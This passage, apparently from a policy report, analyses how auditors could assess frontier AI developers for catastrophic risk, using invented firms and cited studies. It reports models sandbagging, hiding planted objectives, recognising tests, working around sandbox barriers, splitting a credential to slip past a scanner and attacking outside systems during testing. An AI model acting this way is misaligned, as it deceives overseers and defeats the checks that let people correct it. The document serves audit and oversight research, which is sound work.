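| Safety case | If it had to cover testing as well as release | Before the tests began | High |
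| Conclusions that lapse | Indirectly, by forcing a new look at the sandbox | When models began to work alone for long periods | Moderate, since findings have different dates |
| Yearly revision | No | January 2027 | Low |
| Revision after incidents | Yes, for later tests | Late July, or May if near misses count | Low, apart from a break when the standard changes |
| Competing verifiers | Perhaps some of them would have | Different for each verifier | High |

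The incident at AISI is a warning against relying on expert judgement alone. AISI's specialists were free to choose their methods, and they chose to leave internet access open. They had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by their own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An expiry condition could have corrected this. OpenAI's earlier models had stopped when they met a barrier, while the new one kept looking for a way around it. A conclusion about a sandbox that was valid only for models that stop would have lapsed before July, though the auditors would still have had to realise what the change meant.

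An open-ended search would have had plenty to find in roughly the ten weeks before the intrusion, when the warnings appeared inside OpenAI's test environment. An auditor who spent ten weeks a year at the company, starting in a random week, would have had about a 38% chance of being there for at least part of that period. Permanent teams would solve this problem, but placing them at every leading developer could occupy half of the world's specialists.

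A safety case could have revealed the issue before any test began. To justify sandbox tests of a model skilled at hacking, the developer would have had to explain why the model could not escape. Saying that the sandbox had no known holes would have been a weak argument, because the model might find holes the developer had missed. But reviewers might have accepted that argument, and they would never have seen it if the standard had required safety cases only for public releases.

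AISI's incident began four days after OpenAI's disclosure, but new commitments and guidance took weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced tighter controls on 18 August, four weeks after the disclosure. The White House accord, which includes a promise to stop models from hacking in unintended ways, came after ten weeks. Federal agencies published ten practices for handling such incidents on 16 October, after more than 12 weeks, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. None of these documents is legally binding, and a binding amendment would probably have taken longer. Only a system that reacted to the near misses in May could have prevented both incidents, and the federal practices do ask developers to share near misses with the government.

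A detailed standard might even have made things worse. Testing with safeguards off and internet access on was common because it shows what a capable attacker could do with the model, and a careful committee could easily have required it in January. The standard therefore has to cover the auditors' tests as well as the developer's.

A common core with an open-ended search is the best compromise among these designs, especially if its conclusions lapse when models change. Suppose Larkfield's auditors find a hole in its sandbox during their open-ended search, while Brackwell's auditors use theirs to examine something else. Readers can't infer that Brackwell's sandbox is safer, but they can still compare the two filters' scores of 93% and 52%. Safety cases would give readers less to compare. Readers could score every case against the same criteria, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety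 Frameworks* (2025) did when it scored 12 companies' safety plans on 65 criteria, but that mostly compares how well companies explain themselves.

Once a danger is known, a plain rule may be the best response to it. The federal practices recommend that models under test connect only to outside addresses on a strict list, through a monitored gateway. An auditor can check this the same way at every company. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. Schuett and colleagues expected a shift from principles to rules, and in this case it took only a few months, though so far the rules are voluntary.

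### Who may loosen the standard

An adaptable standard can become weaker as well as stronger. If officials can raise the pass mark for filters from 90% to 99.5% when models become more dangerous, they can also lower it to 70% when a developer threatens to move abroad. Companies' own plans already allow such decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal experts recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject the recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

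The easiest protection is to make officials publish their reasons for every change. Illinois already requires companies to justify changes to their own frameworks. But officials can publish bad reasons, and most readers won't know enough to object. Requiring auditors to report each result under both the old and new versions of the standard for a year would help more. If Larkfield's filter still stops 81% of requests, but fails under the old pass mark and passes under the new, lower one, anyone can see that the filter hasn't improved. Reporting both results would also let readers compare audits from before and after the change.

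A legislature could also write minimum requirements into the statute, so that regulators could demand more than 90% but never less. Officials could still weaken the standard by filling the pool with easier requests, so outside experts would have to confirm that each new pool was at least as hard as the last. Because a minimum also has all the weaknesses of a fixed standard, it should cover only the few requirements that lawmakers expect to want for many years.

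The law can also limit who may change the standard. Developers know their models well and should be able to propose amendments, but they should not vote on them. Loosening the standard should be harder than tightening it. For example, a regulator might tighten a requirement for six months with immediate effect, while loosening it permanently would require public notice, independent advice and a waiting period. The original statute should set out this procedure, so that it is settled before any company has a stake in a particular change.

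This imbalance could go too far, because requirements that are easy to add and hard to remove will accumulate. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements. These failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and critics also considered them too burdensome. From the 1990s the regulators moved towards broader principles. Loosening a detailed rule therefore does not always reduce safety.

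It is also not always obvious which changes loosen a standard. If the January standard had required auditors to test models with open internet access, dropping that requirement in July would have looked like less testing but made the public safer. The regulator should be able to suspend a dangerous requirement at once, but the suspension should end after six months unless it goes through the full procedure.

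## Which global catastrophic risks an audit should cover

Even an adaptable standard needs an initial list of dangers. Many people want audits because they fear a worldwide catastrophe, but the laws passed so far describe much smaller disasters.

### From 50 deaths to ten million

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, is a collection by 25 experts on dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. According to a review by Baum (2009), the editors define serious damage on a global scale as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. The book also has chapters on totalitarian government and social collapse, so a global catastrophe in this sense can take years.

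The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as codified, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", with no numerical threshold. It defines existential risk separately, as the potential for human extinction. Its examples of threats include asteroid impacts, severe pandemics, and the accidental or deliberate misuse of emerging technologies.

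Illinois defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A bad train crash can kill 50 people. Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold is 200,000 times higher for deaths and 10,000 times higher for damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in all the US bills it compares, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of SB 53 that used 100 deaths.

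Lawmakers have good reasons to use the lower figure. If developers had to plan only for disasters that could kill 10 million people, Larkfield could argue that any such disaster was too speculative to be foreseeable. Smaller disasters can also have the same causes as larger ones. If Larkfield's filter lets through a request for help with a nerve agent, it might also let through one for help with a pandemic virus, and an auditor can test the filter with both kinds of request.

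However, a single low threshold treats very different risks alike. Suppose that each year Osier has a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to a chemical attack that kills 100 people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that kills 10 million. Multiplying probability by deaths gives one expected death a year from the attack and 1,000 from the pandemic. Both disasters are well above the Illinois threshold, and a developer that spent all its effort on preventing the attack could still publish a respectable framework. Auditors should therefore ask how the company divides its effort between disasters of different sizes.

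### Testing the Illinois definition

An incident that kills many people meets the definition only if the model does one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Eight invented cases show what the definition covers.

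| Case | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Osier teaches an amateur to make a nerve agent | Usually | The law names chemical weapons, but excludes information that is public in a similar form |
| A criminal directs Osier, step by step, in an attack on a power grid | Probably not | A human is overseeing the cyberattack |
| Osier escapes from a test and disables hospital computers | Yes, if the harm could pass the threshold | It acts without oversight and evades control |
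| One trick defeats the filters of five companies | In part | Each company answers for its own model, and the harm must come from a single incident |
| Osier's bad medical advice kills one patient a week | No | There is no single incident, and bad advice is not on the list |
| Larkfield uses a stronger model only in-house | Yes | The law covers development, storage and use as well as release |
| Osier designs a more capable successor | Only indirectly | Self-improvement is not on the list |
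| A federal agency uses Osier in a lawful cyberattack | No | The law excludes lawful federal activity |

The exclusion for public information complicates the first case. Every fact Osier gives the amateur may be in some library, but Osier might also collect those facts, correct the amateur's mistakes and explain which step went wrong. Larkfield could say the information was already public. An auditor could answer that no public source offers it in a "substantially similar form", because a textbook can't answer questions. The law doesn't settle this, so auditors should measure how much Osier's help adds to what an amateur can do with a search engine.

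The gap in the second case is more surprising, since criminal hacking is one of the most familiar dangers of AI. The law would cover the risk of Osier attacking the grid by itself, but apparently not the risk of an attack in which a skilled criminal supervised each step, even if the same number of people died. It apparently also wouldn't cover the risk of someone using Osier to plan a bombing with ordinary explosives. Larkfield can still include these risks in its framework, but the law doesn't seem to require it to.

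The law requires developers to plan for a wider range of escapes from control than they must report. Larkfield must plan for an escape that could kill more than 50 people, but it must report an escape that injures nobody only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in doing so showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's long-running model, which split a login credential in two to get past a scanner, might have met the first two conditions. Whether it met the third is a matter of opinion, and the developer would make the first judgement.

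The words "single incident" exclude most harm that builds up slowly. An AI system that killed one patient a week would cause 52 deaths a year, which is more than the threshold, but each death would be a separate incident. Five frauds of $300 million each would also be excluded, though together they cost $1.5 billion. The law doesn't define "incident", so lawyers could argue about whether a computer worm that infects 10,000 companies over a month causes one incident or thousands. The European Union's approach is broader and, according to CSIS, includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights, environmental harm and large-scale manipulation.

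The law's coverage of internal use is one of its strengths. Larkfield's framework must cover the risk that an unreleased model gets around oversight, and Larkfield must send the state a summary of any assessment of such risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. But the public may hear nothing about the model, because Larkfield must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others.

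AI that builds better AI fits the definition poorly, because designing a successor is neither an attack nor an escape. The danger is that AI research could speed up so much that people no longer understand or control the systems it produces. Larkfield would have to consider this danger only as a possible cause of one of the listed harms. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists potential recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research, among the new problems that California still has to address. Random Length News reports that the state's expert panel has proposed a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

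Another reason the law largely excludes government is that only a "person" can be a developer, and the definition of a person covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups. If a government laboratory trained a model as dangerous as Osier, the law would not require an audit of it. Illinois could hardly inspect a federal weapons laboratory anyway. But Bostrom and Ćirković's book gives reason to worry about catastrophes such as a totalitarian government with powerful AI, which state audits of private companies would do little to prevent.

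Some of these gaps resulted from bargaining. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, California's legislators folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and added exemptions for some model outputs to meet opponents' objections. Illinois then followed California's template.

### What auditors would examine for each risk

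Auditors could start from the four categories that Brundage and colleagues propose. These are broader than the Illinois list and would cover the criminal's attack on the power grid. An audit of Larkfield for the most catastrophic dangers might look like this.

| Risk | Capability tests | Safeguards | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | How much further amateurs get on harmless substitute tasks with Osier than without it | Whether the filter stops new requests, including a job split into innocent-looking steps | Who can use the unfiltered version, and whether anyone checks what they ask |
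| Cyberattacks | Whether Osier can break into well-defended practice networks | How quickly Larkfield finds and bans abusive users | Whether a model under test can reach real computers |
| Loss of control | Whether Osier hides its actions or works around barriers when that helps it finish a task | Whether monitors catch misbehaviour that auditors have staged, and how fast staff can stop the model | Which passwords, tools and permissions the company's own AI agents hold |
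| AI that builds better AI | How much of a researcher's work Osier can do alone | Which steps need a person's approval, and whether that person has time to understand them | How much computing power goes to automated research, and how fast the research is speeding up |

Auditing the risks in the first two rows is closest to what evaluators already do. For the risk in the last row, auditors depend most on company records and interviews, because tests of a finished model can't show how much of the work on its successor the model is already doing. METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic is the closest existing example of this kind of audit.

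The security of model weights matters for every row of the table, though for different reasons. Stolen weights would let someone who wants a weapon use Osier without its filter, and would help a rival developer build something better sooner. In the loss-of-control case, Osier itself may copy its weights to computers that Larkfield doesn't run. Auditors should therefore test the defences against outsiders, employees and the company's own AI agents. They should also check for tampering, since an employee could alter a model so that it misbehaves on a secret signal. Illinois requires frameworks to address the unauthorised transfer and modification of unreleased weights.

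Auditors would use the records to reconstruct how a decision to release a model was made. They would find out which test results the head of safety had seen on the day of signing, whether anyone objected and what came of it, and whether Larkfield has ever delayed a model because of a bad result. A company that has approved every release on time may have excellent models or a meaningless procedure, and the best way to tell is to check the records of its closest decisions.

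Examining a model only at release may be too late. Illinois asks developers to review their safeguards before they deploy a model or use it "extensively" in-house, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. For loss of control and self-improvement, auditors should also examine decisions to begin a large training run, switch off safeguards for a test, or give a model access to the company's research computers.

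### What no audit of one company can see

Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance per year that someone finds a way around its biology filter. If the filters fail independently, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one fails and about a 3 in a billion chance that all five fail. If all five developers bought the same filter from one supplier, the chance that at least one fails and the chance that all five fail would both be 2%. The five audit reports might be identical in both cases.

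Whether independent or shared weaknesses are worse depends on the danger. A terrorist needs only one weak filter, so five independent filters offer more chances to find one. But if hospitals and banks rely on these companies' models and expect to switch to another when one fails, a flaw that disables all five at once is far more serious. An auditor who examines only Larkfield can't tell whether the other companies share its weaknesses.

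A user could also split a dangerous task across several models. Osier might answer three harmless-looking questions, Brackwell's model another three, and a third company's model the rest, so the user would look innocent to each company's monitors.

Small risks also add up. If eight developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and each auditor finds that acceptable, the combined risk is about 0.8% per year and nearly 8% over a decade. Auditors don't have to report this combined risk, and no company is accountable for it.

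Sharing incident reports would help developers deal with flaws their systems have in common. If Larkfield learns that a trick beats its filter, Brackwell should hear about it that day. Illinois will instead collect reports from companies and, from January 2029, publish an anonymised summary once a year. Its officials may pass individual reports to the federal government or other state agencies, but the law doesn't clearly provide a way to warn a rival developer. Developers need a separate confidential channel for early warnings that include technical details, because a public description would also help attackers.

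A single audit team could examine several companies together. It might send the same 2,000 requests to all five filters, ask each company which outside components it uses, and test whether several models together can complete a task that one model refuses. This would require contracts that let auditors combine what they learn at different companies, but developers have been discussing whether to bar embedded evaluators from working for their rivals.

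A public body would have to add up the risks. The G7 countries have started on one part of this by asking finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). In the United States, the 2022 act already requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate a wider assessment, covering all global catastrophic risks, with senior officials from more than a dozen parts of government. But after the first report, which was due in December 2023, the U.S. Code requires a new one only every ten years. That interval may be short enough for supervolcanoes, but it is far too long for AI.

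The body would also need power to act on what it finds. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that standards, verification and transparency may be too slow if a catastrophe is about to happen. The group wants federal experts to have legal authority to plan for and respond to such an emergency.

### Audits across borders

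A pathogen designed with Osier's help could kill people in countries that have never regulated or even used it. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint statement on this problem. The text, on the website of the Finnish president as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. It makes three requests:

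1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation.
3. Members of the United Nations should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

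Jefferson Public Radio, citing Finland's foreign ministry, reported that nearly 30 countries supported the statement by October. It is the broadest international endorsement of independent evaluation so far, but it is not binding. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it does not create an agency or specify the thresholds. The signatories also ask for testing before deployment, although the attacks that alarmed them came from models still being tested.

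The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a new body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. But he wants to leave its form open so that nobody rejects it merely for belonging to the UN, according to Enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report of his interview with Politico.

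Another declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, followed on 9 November after President Macron of France brought governments and developers together. It lists risks in more detail. Its evaluations are to focus on loss of control and on malicious use, especially in cybersecurity and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). This would include criminal uses and risks to the power grid. The signatories also promise to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository, and to strengthen early warnings. Governments promise to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

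Together, these promises would supply much of what an audit of one company lacks. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he did not object to the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments and ten companies among the signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

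Few governments are close to accepting each other's audits. Australia and Canada have agreed to exchange information on evaluations and to support internationally recognised practices, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia and Canada agree to strengthen cooperation on AI safety*. That could lead to mutual recognition, but neither country has to accept the other's findings. Catastrophic risks are a promising place to begin mutual recognition, since some findings about them hold everywhere. Poorly guarded model weights are as dangerous to people in Nairobi as to people in Chicago, while a finding about bias in hiring may depend heavily on local law and population.

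Recognition does not address developers that no audit law covers. Suppose five developers pose equal risks and two are not covered. If audits halve the risk at the other three, the total falls by only 30%. A developer may not be covered because of where it works or because its models use too little computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time would fall below California's threshold, although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack or trick than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

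Those tests also show what outsiders can do without a developer's cooperation. Anyone can test open weights, but outsiders can't examine a Chinese company's unreleased models or learn how it decides what to release. Access to markets offers some leverage. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries and California could pool their economic influence over the largest companies. This could work on a company that wants customers in those places, but it would fail with one that sells nothing there or gives its models away.

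Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has a national one. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have already created a national standard in effect, because developers will operate the same models across the country. If so, Illinois could by default set the terms of audits for much of the world, and those audits would have the same gaps as its definition.

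### Catastrophes or harms that are already happening

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused them of "gambling with our lives". He claimed that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). People who share this fear see auditing for any other risk as a waste of scarce experts.

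Their case doesn't depend on Coxon's timetable. A company can learn from many small failures, and courts can compensate the victims, but nobody can rely on learning from a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Baum describes a chapter by the judge Richard Posner that uses cost-benefit analysis to argue that society should do far more about such risks, even on very weak assumptions about the value of humanity's survival. Senator Mary Edly-Allen made a more modest version of the argument for the Illinois law she sponsored, saying she wants safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (quoted in Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

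Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, wants policy based on today's AI and that of the near future. He told a conference that figures such as a 10% chance of extinction are a "gut vibe check" that misleads the public, CityNews reports. He also worries that a few Silicon Valley companies will write rules that keep out competitors, which would include Cohere. His criticism of the figures is sound, but the risk could still be large even if nobody can calculate it.

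Others object that audits focused on catastrophe leave out people AI is already harming. In their guidelines, O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues call for experts in privacy, mental health and bias as well as in cybersecurity and physical safety. Under the Illinois law, an auditor who found that Osier encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves would have no duty to mention it, and Larkfield could still advertise that it had "substantially complied" with an AI safety law.

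There is little evidence on whether attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to current harms. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that speakers at the February 2025 summit dismissed existential risk as science fiction, but that discussion of current harms was also notably muted. Economic ambitions took up much of the agenda. This is only one event, but it suggests that talking less about catastrophe doesn't automatically lead to more discussion of current harms.

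Within an audit, however, each added subject leaves less time for the others. A team with ten weeks has 50 working days, or five days for each of ten subjects, while AEF-1 states that an evaluation often needs 20 or more. Adding bias and mental health to the list could therefore make all ten examinations shallow, including the one on biological weapons.

Separate audits would avoid most of this. Different specialists would test virology knowledge and study emotional dependence, so the two audits would compete mainly for money and the time of Larkfield's staff. They could share the records of incidents and release decisions. The compulsory catastrophic-risk audit's title should make its scope obvious, and the audit should cover human-directed cyberattacks and AI that builds better AI, which the Illinois definition mostly leaves out. Harms such as discrimination and self-harm need audits with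 their own criteria, and lawmakers have no good reason to wait for a catastrophe standard before writing them.

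## How much confidence an audit can give about a catastrophe that has not happened

Even with a good list of risks, Larkfield's auditors would have no past catastrophes to learn from, because no AI system has yet caused a global one. An insurer can estimate next year's car crashes from last year's, but auditors have to judge how likely a catastrophe is from tests in which none happened, and there is a mathematical limit to how much they can conclude from such tests.

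### What 3,000 clean trials rule out

Suppose auditors give Osier 3,000 tasks and it never does anything seriously harmful. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the highest *p* that would still give such a run at least a 5% chance. This is about 3/*n*, or 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 tasks. A model that failed on average once in every 1,000 tasks would still complete all 3,000 without a failure about 5% of the time.

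If people use Osier a billion times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means a million failures a day. The real number may be zero, but the test can't exclude a million. The auditors would need three billion trials without a failure, equal to three days of real use, to bring the upper limit down to one failure a day.

Even these limits rest on the generous assumptions that the trials are independent, the tasks resemble what people really ask, the auditors recognise a failure when it happens, and Osier behaves in use as it did in the test. If the 3,000 tasks are rewordings of 30 ideas, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would raise the limit to about 1 in 10.

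The second assumption fails for rare dangers. If one use in ten million comes from somebody trying to make a biological weapon, a random sample of 3,000 uses will almost certainly include none. The auditors can add such requests on purpose, as they do when they test the filter. But they are then measuring the failure rate on their own requests, and nobody knows how closely those match what a real terrorist would ask.

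Deliberate harm is harder to rule out, because attackers try one approach after another until something works and then reuse it, rather than choosing requests at random. If a safeguard fails on average once in 1,000 independent attempts, someone who makes 10,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

### What a pass is worth

Auditors can also ask whether Osier is a dangerous model, meaning one that could cause a catastrophe if Larkfield released it. Suppose the chance is 10% before any testing, and the audit detects 80% of dangerous models and never flags a harmless one. Out of 1,000 models like Osier, 100 would be dangerous. The audit would catch 80 of them and pass the other 20, along with the 900 harmless ones. So 20 of the 920 models that passed would be dangerous, or about 2.2%.

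Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and an audit passes every safe model but detects only 30% of the dangerous ones. It then passes 970 models, 70 of which are dangerous. The chance that a model is dangerous despite its pass is about 7.2%, not much lower than the 10% before the audit.

| Chance of danger before the audit | After a pass, if the audit detects 80% | After a pass, if the audit detects 30% |
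|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 41.2% |

Nobody knows the right starting figure, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. Someone who started at 50% would still be more worried after a pass from the better audit than someone who started at 10% was before any audit. An audit can move both estimates in the same direction, but it won't settle the disagreement.

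A second audit helps only if it can find what the first one missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and an audit detects 30% of the dangerous models and passes all the safe ones. A model that passes has a 7.2% chance of being dangerous. If a second audit has the same detection rate and its misses are unrelated to the first audit's, 49 dangerous models pass both, and the chance falls to about 5.2%. If both teams use the same methods and overlook the same models, it stays at 7.2%.

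### Ability that the test does not bring out

One reason for a low detection rate is weak elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it suitable tools, better instructions, more time or extra training. If Osier fails a virology task, it may lack the knowledge, or the testers may have set the task up badly. In the second case, a criminal with more patience could get further than the auditors did.

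A model may also perform below its ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to hide part of their ability. A second team of three or four people had 160 working hours to identify them. The second team caught one of the two but missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging.

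The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models themselves. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues don't offer a general detection rate, because they had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round. The first team had also given the honest models odd habits to mislead the auditors, which real developers would seldom do.

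The false accusations matter because the calculation above assumed there would be none. A test that flags harmless models as often as dangerous ones gives no information about which models are dangerous, and a regulator who acted on it would block everybody.

The experiment also showed that training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. This training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it was an unreliable way to identify sandbagging. But auditors may not need to identify it. They could train a copy of Osier in this way and treat the higher score as its real ability, whether or not Osier had been sandbagging.

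This remedy has limits. Training on examples from other kinds of task didn't work, and auditors can't safely write a good sample answer for every dangerous task. Training may also reveal a hidden ability more easily in models that researchers trained to hide it than in models that came to hide it in some other way. Auditors also need permission to train the model, which black-box access doesn't include.

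### When the model recognises the test

Tests are also less informative if a model can tell them from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, measured this ability in 12 models by asking each to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use.

The main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 50%. The 12 models scored between 76% and 89%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the three commercial families examined, the newest model had the highest score.

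These figures depend on how the researchers ask. Questions that worked well on one model underestimated another model's awareness by up to eight percentage points. The study also measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and a model might never consider the question unprompted.

Most evidence on whether models recognize tests without being asked comes from developers, who search the reasoning that models write before they answer. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training in 2025.

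For Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, the figure was only 0.8%. But Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases when it analysed the model's internal activity. A newer method found such signs 16% of the time, even though the model never mentioned a test. An auditor who reads only the written reasoning may therefore miss most of this awareness. The rates come from different tests, so they don't show whether awareness has gone up or down.

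Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed its remarks about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The first result means the ordinary test had understated the misbehaviour by nearly half.

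Other studies found weaker effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and others, who found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and others, who found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. So the problem is probably serious for some models and small for others, and auditors can't assume in advance which kind they are auditing.

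If Osier recognises 80% of its 3,000 trials as tests, and might have behaved differently had it not, only the other 600 trials are evidence about real use. The upper limit the audit can put on its failure rate then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume awareness is always present and affects every black-box test. It wants evaluators to have the model's raw reasoning, permission to train the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to its internal activity. It also says that outsiders should get equivalent access for any method a developer has used in its own tests. Apollo Research is in the business of evaluating models and would gain from wider access, but the o3 experiment supports its case, because it depended on editing the model's reasoning, which nobody can do through an ordinary customer connection.

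### Auditing models with a planted secret

An auditor can learn a method's detection rate only by testing it on models with known faults. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, describes an early experiment of this kind that Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to give whatever answers it believed the automated graders used in training would score highly, even when users would not want them. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

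Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model requests and read its answers, much as a customer could, and did not find it.

This is often cited as evidence for deep access, and it does provide some, but the evidence is limited to one failure by one team. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. As Taylor and colleagues point out, earlier games of this kind also included no innocent models designed to provoke false accusations.

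A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), had less clear-cut results. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. The auditor, an AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It could offer ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right.

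The automated auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary chat, and in 58% using the best tool, which had another AI model generate many varied prompts. If those were detection rates for dangerous models, passing the audit would lower a 10% chance that a model is dangerous to about 6.7% with ordinary chat and about 4.5% with the best tool.

A pass in a real audit could provide less assurance than this experiment suggests. The auditor knew that every model was hiding something, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The experiment also couldn't count false alarms, because it included no models without something hidden. Success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool reached 86.6% on one group, but most of its advantage disappeared on the hardest models.

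Tools for examining a model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that used only its answers. The auditors were very different from those in the 2025 experiment, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their automated auditor often left useful tools unused or failed to draw the right conclusion from their output. Skilled people might have done better with the same tools. Access to a model's internals therefore helps only auditors who can interpret what they find, and there are few of them.

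### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels to indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusion. An auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are bad, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe. The last column of the table gives their forecasts from January 2026. The dates for the top two levels assumed large investments soon afterwards.

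| Level and length | What auditors can examine | What they can detect | What they can miss | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already feasible |
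| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems; training logs, decision records and past incidents; staff in several departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; favourable results that the company has picked out | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high: several years | Any system, process or decision, including weights, training data and major decisions as staff make them | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware | Perhaps early 2027 |
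| AAL-4, very high: continuous | All of this, plus physical inspections at short notice and tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

At Larkfield, an AAL-1 audit could find that the filter lets dangerous requests through. An AAL-2 audit could also find that the head of safety had signed late, because the auditors would compare the release records with what staff told them. If Larkfield kept a second, unfiltered model on computers it never mentioned, auditors would probably need AAL-3 to find it.

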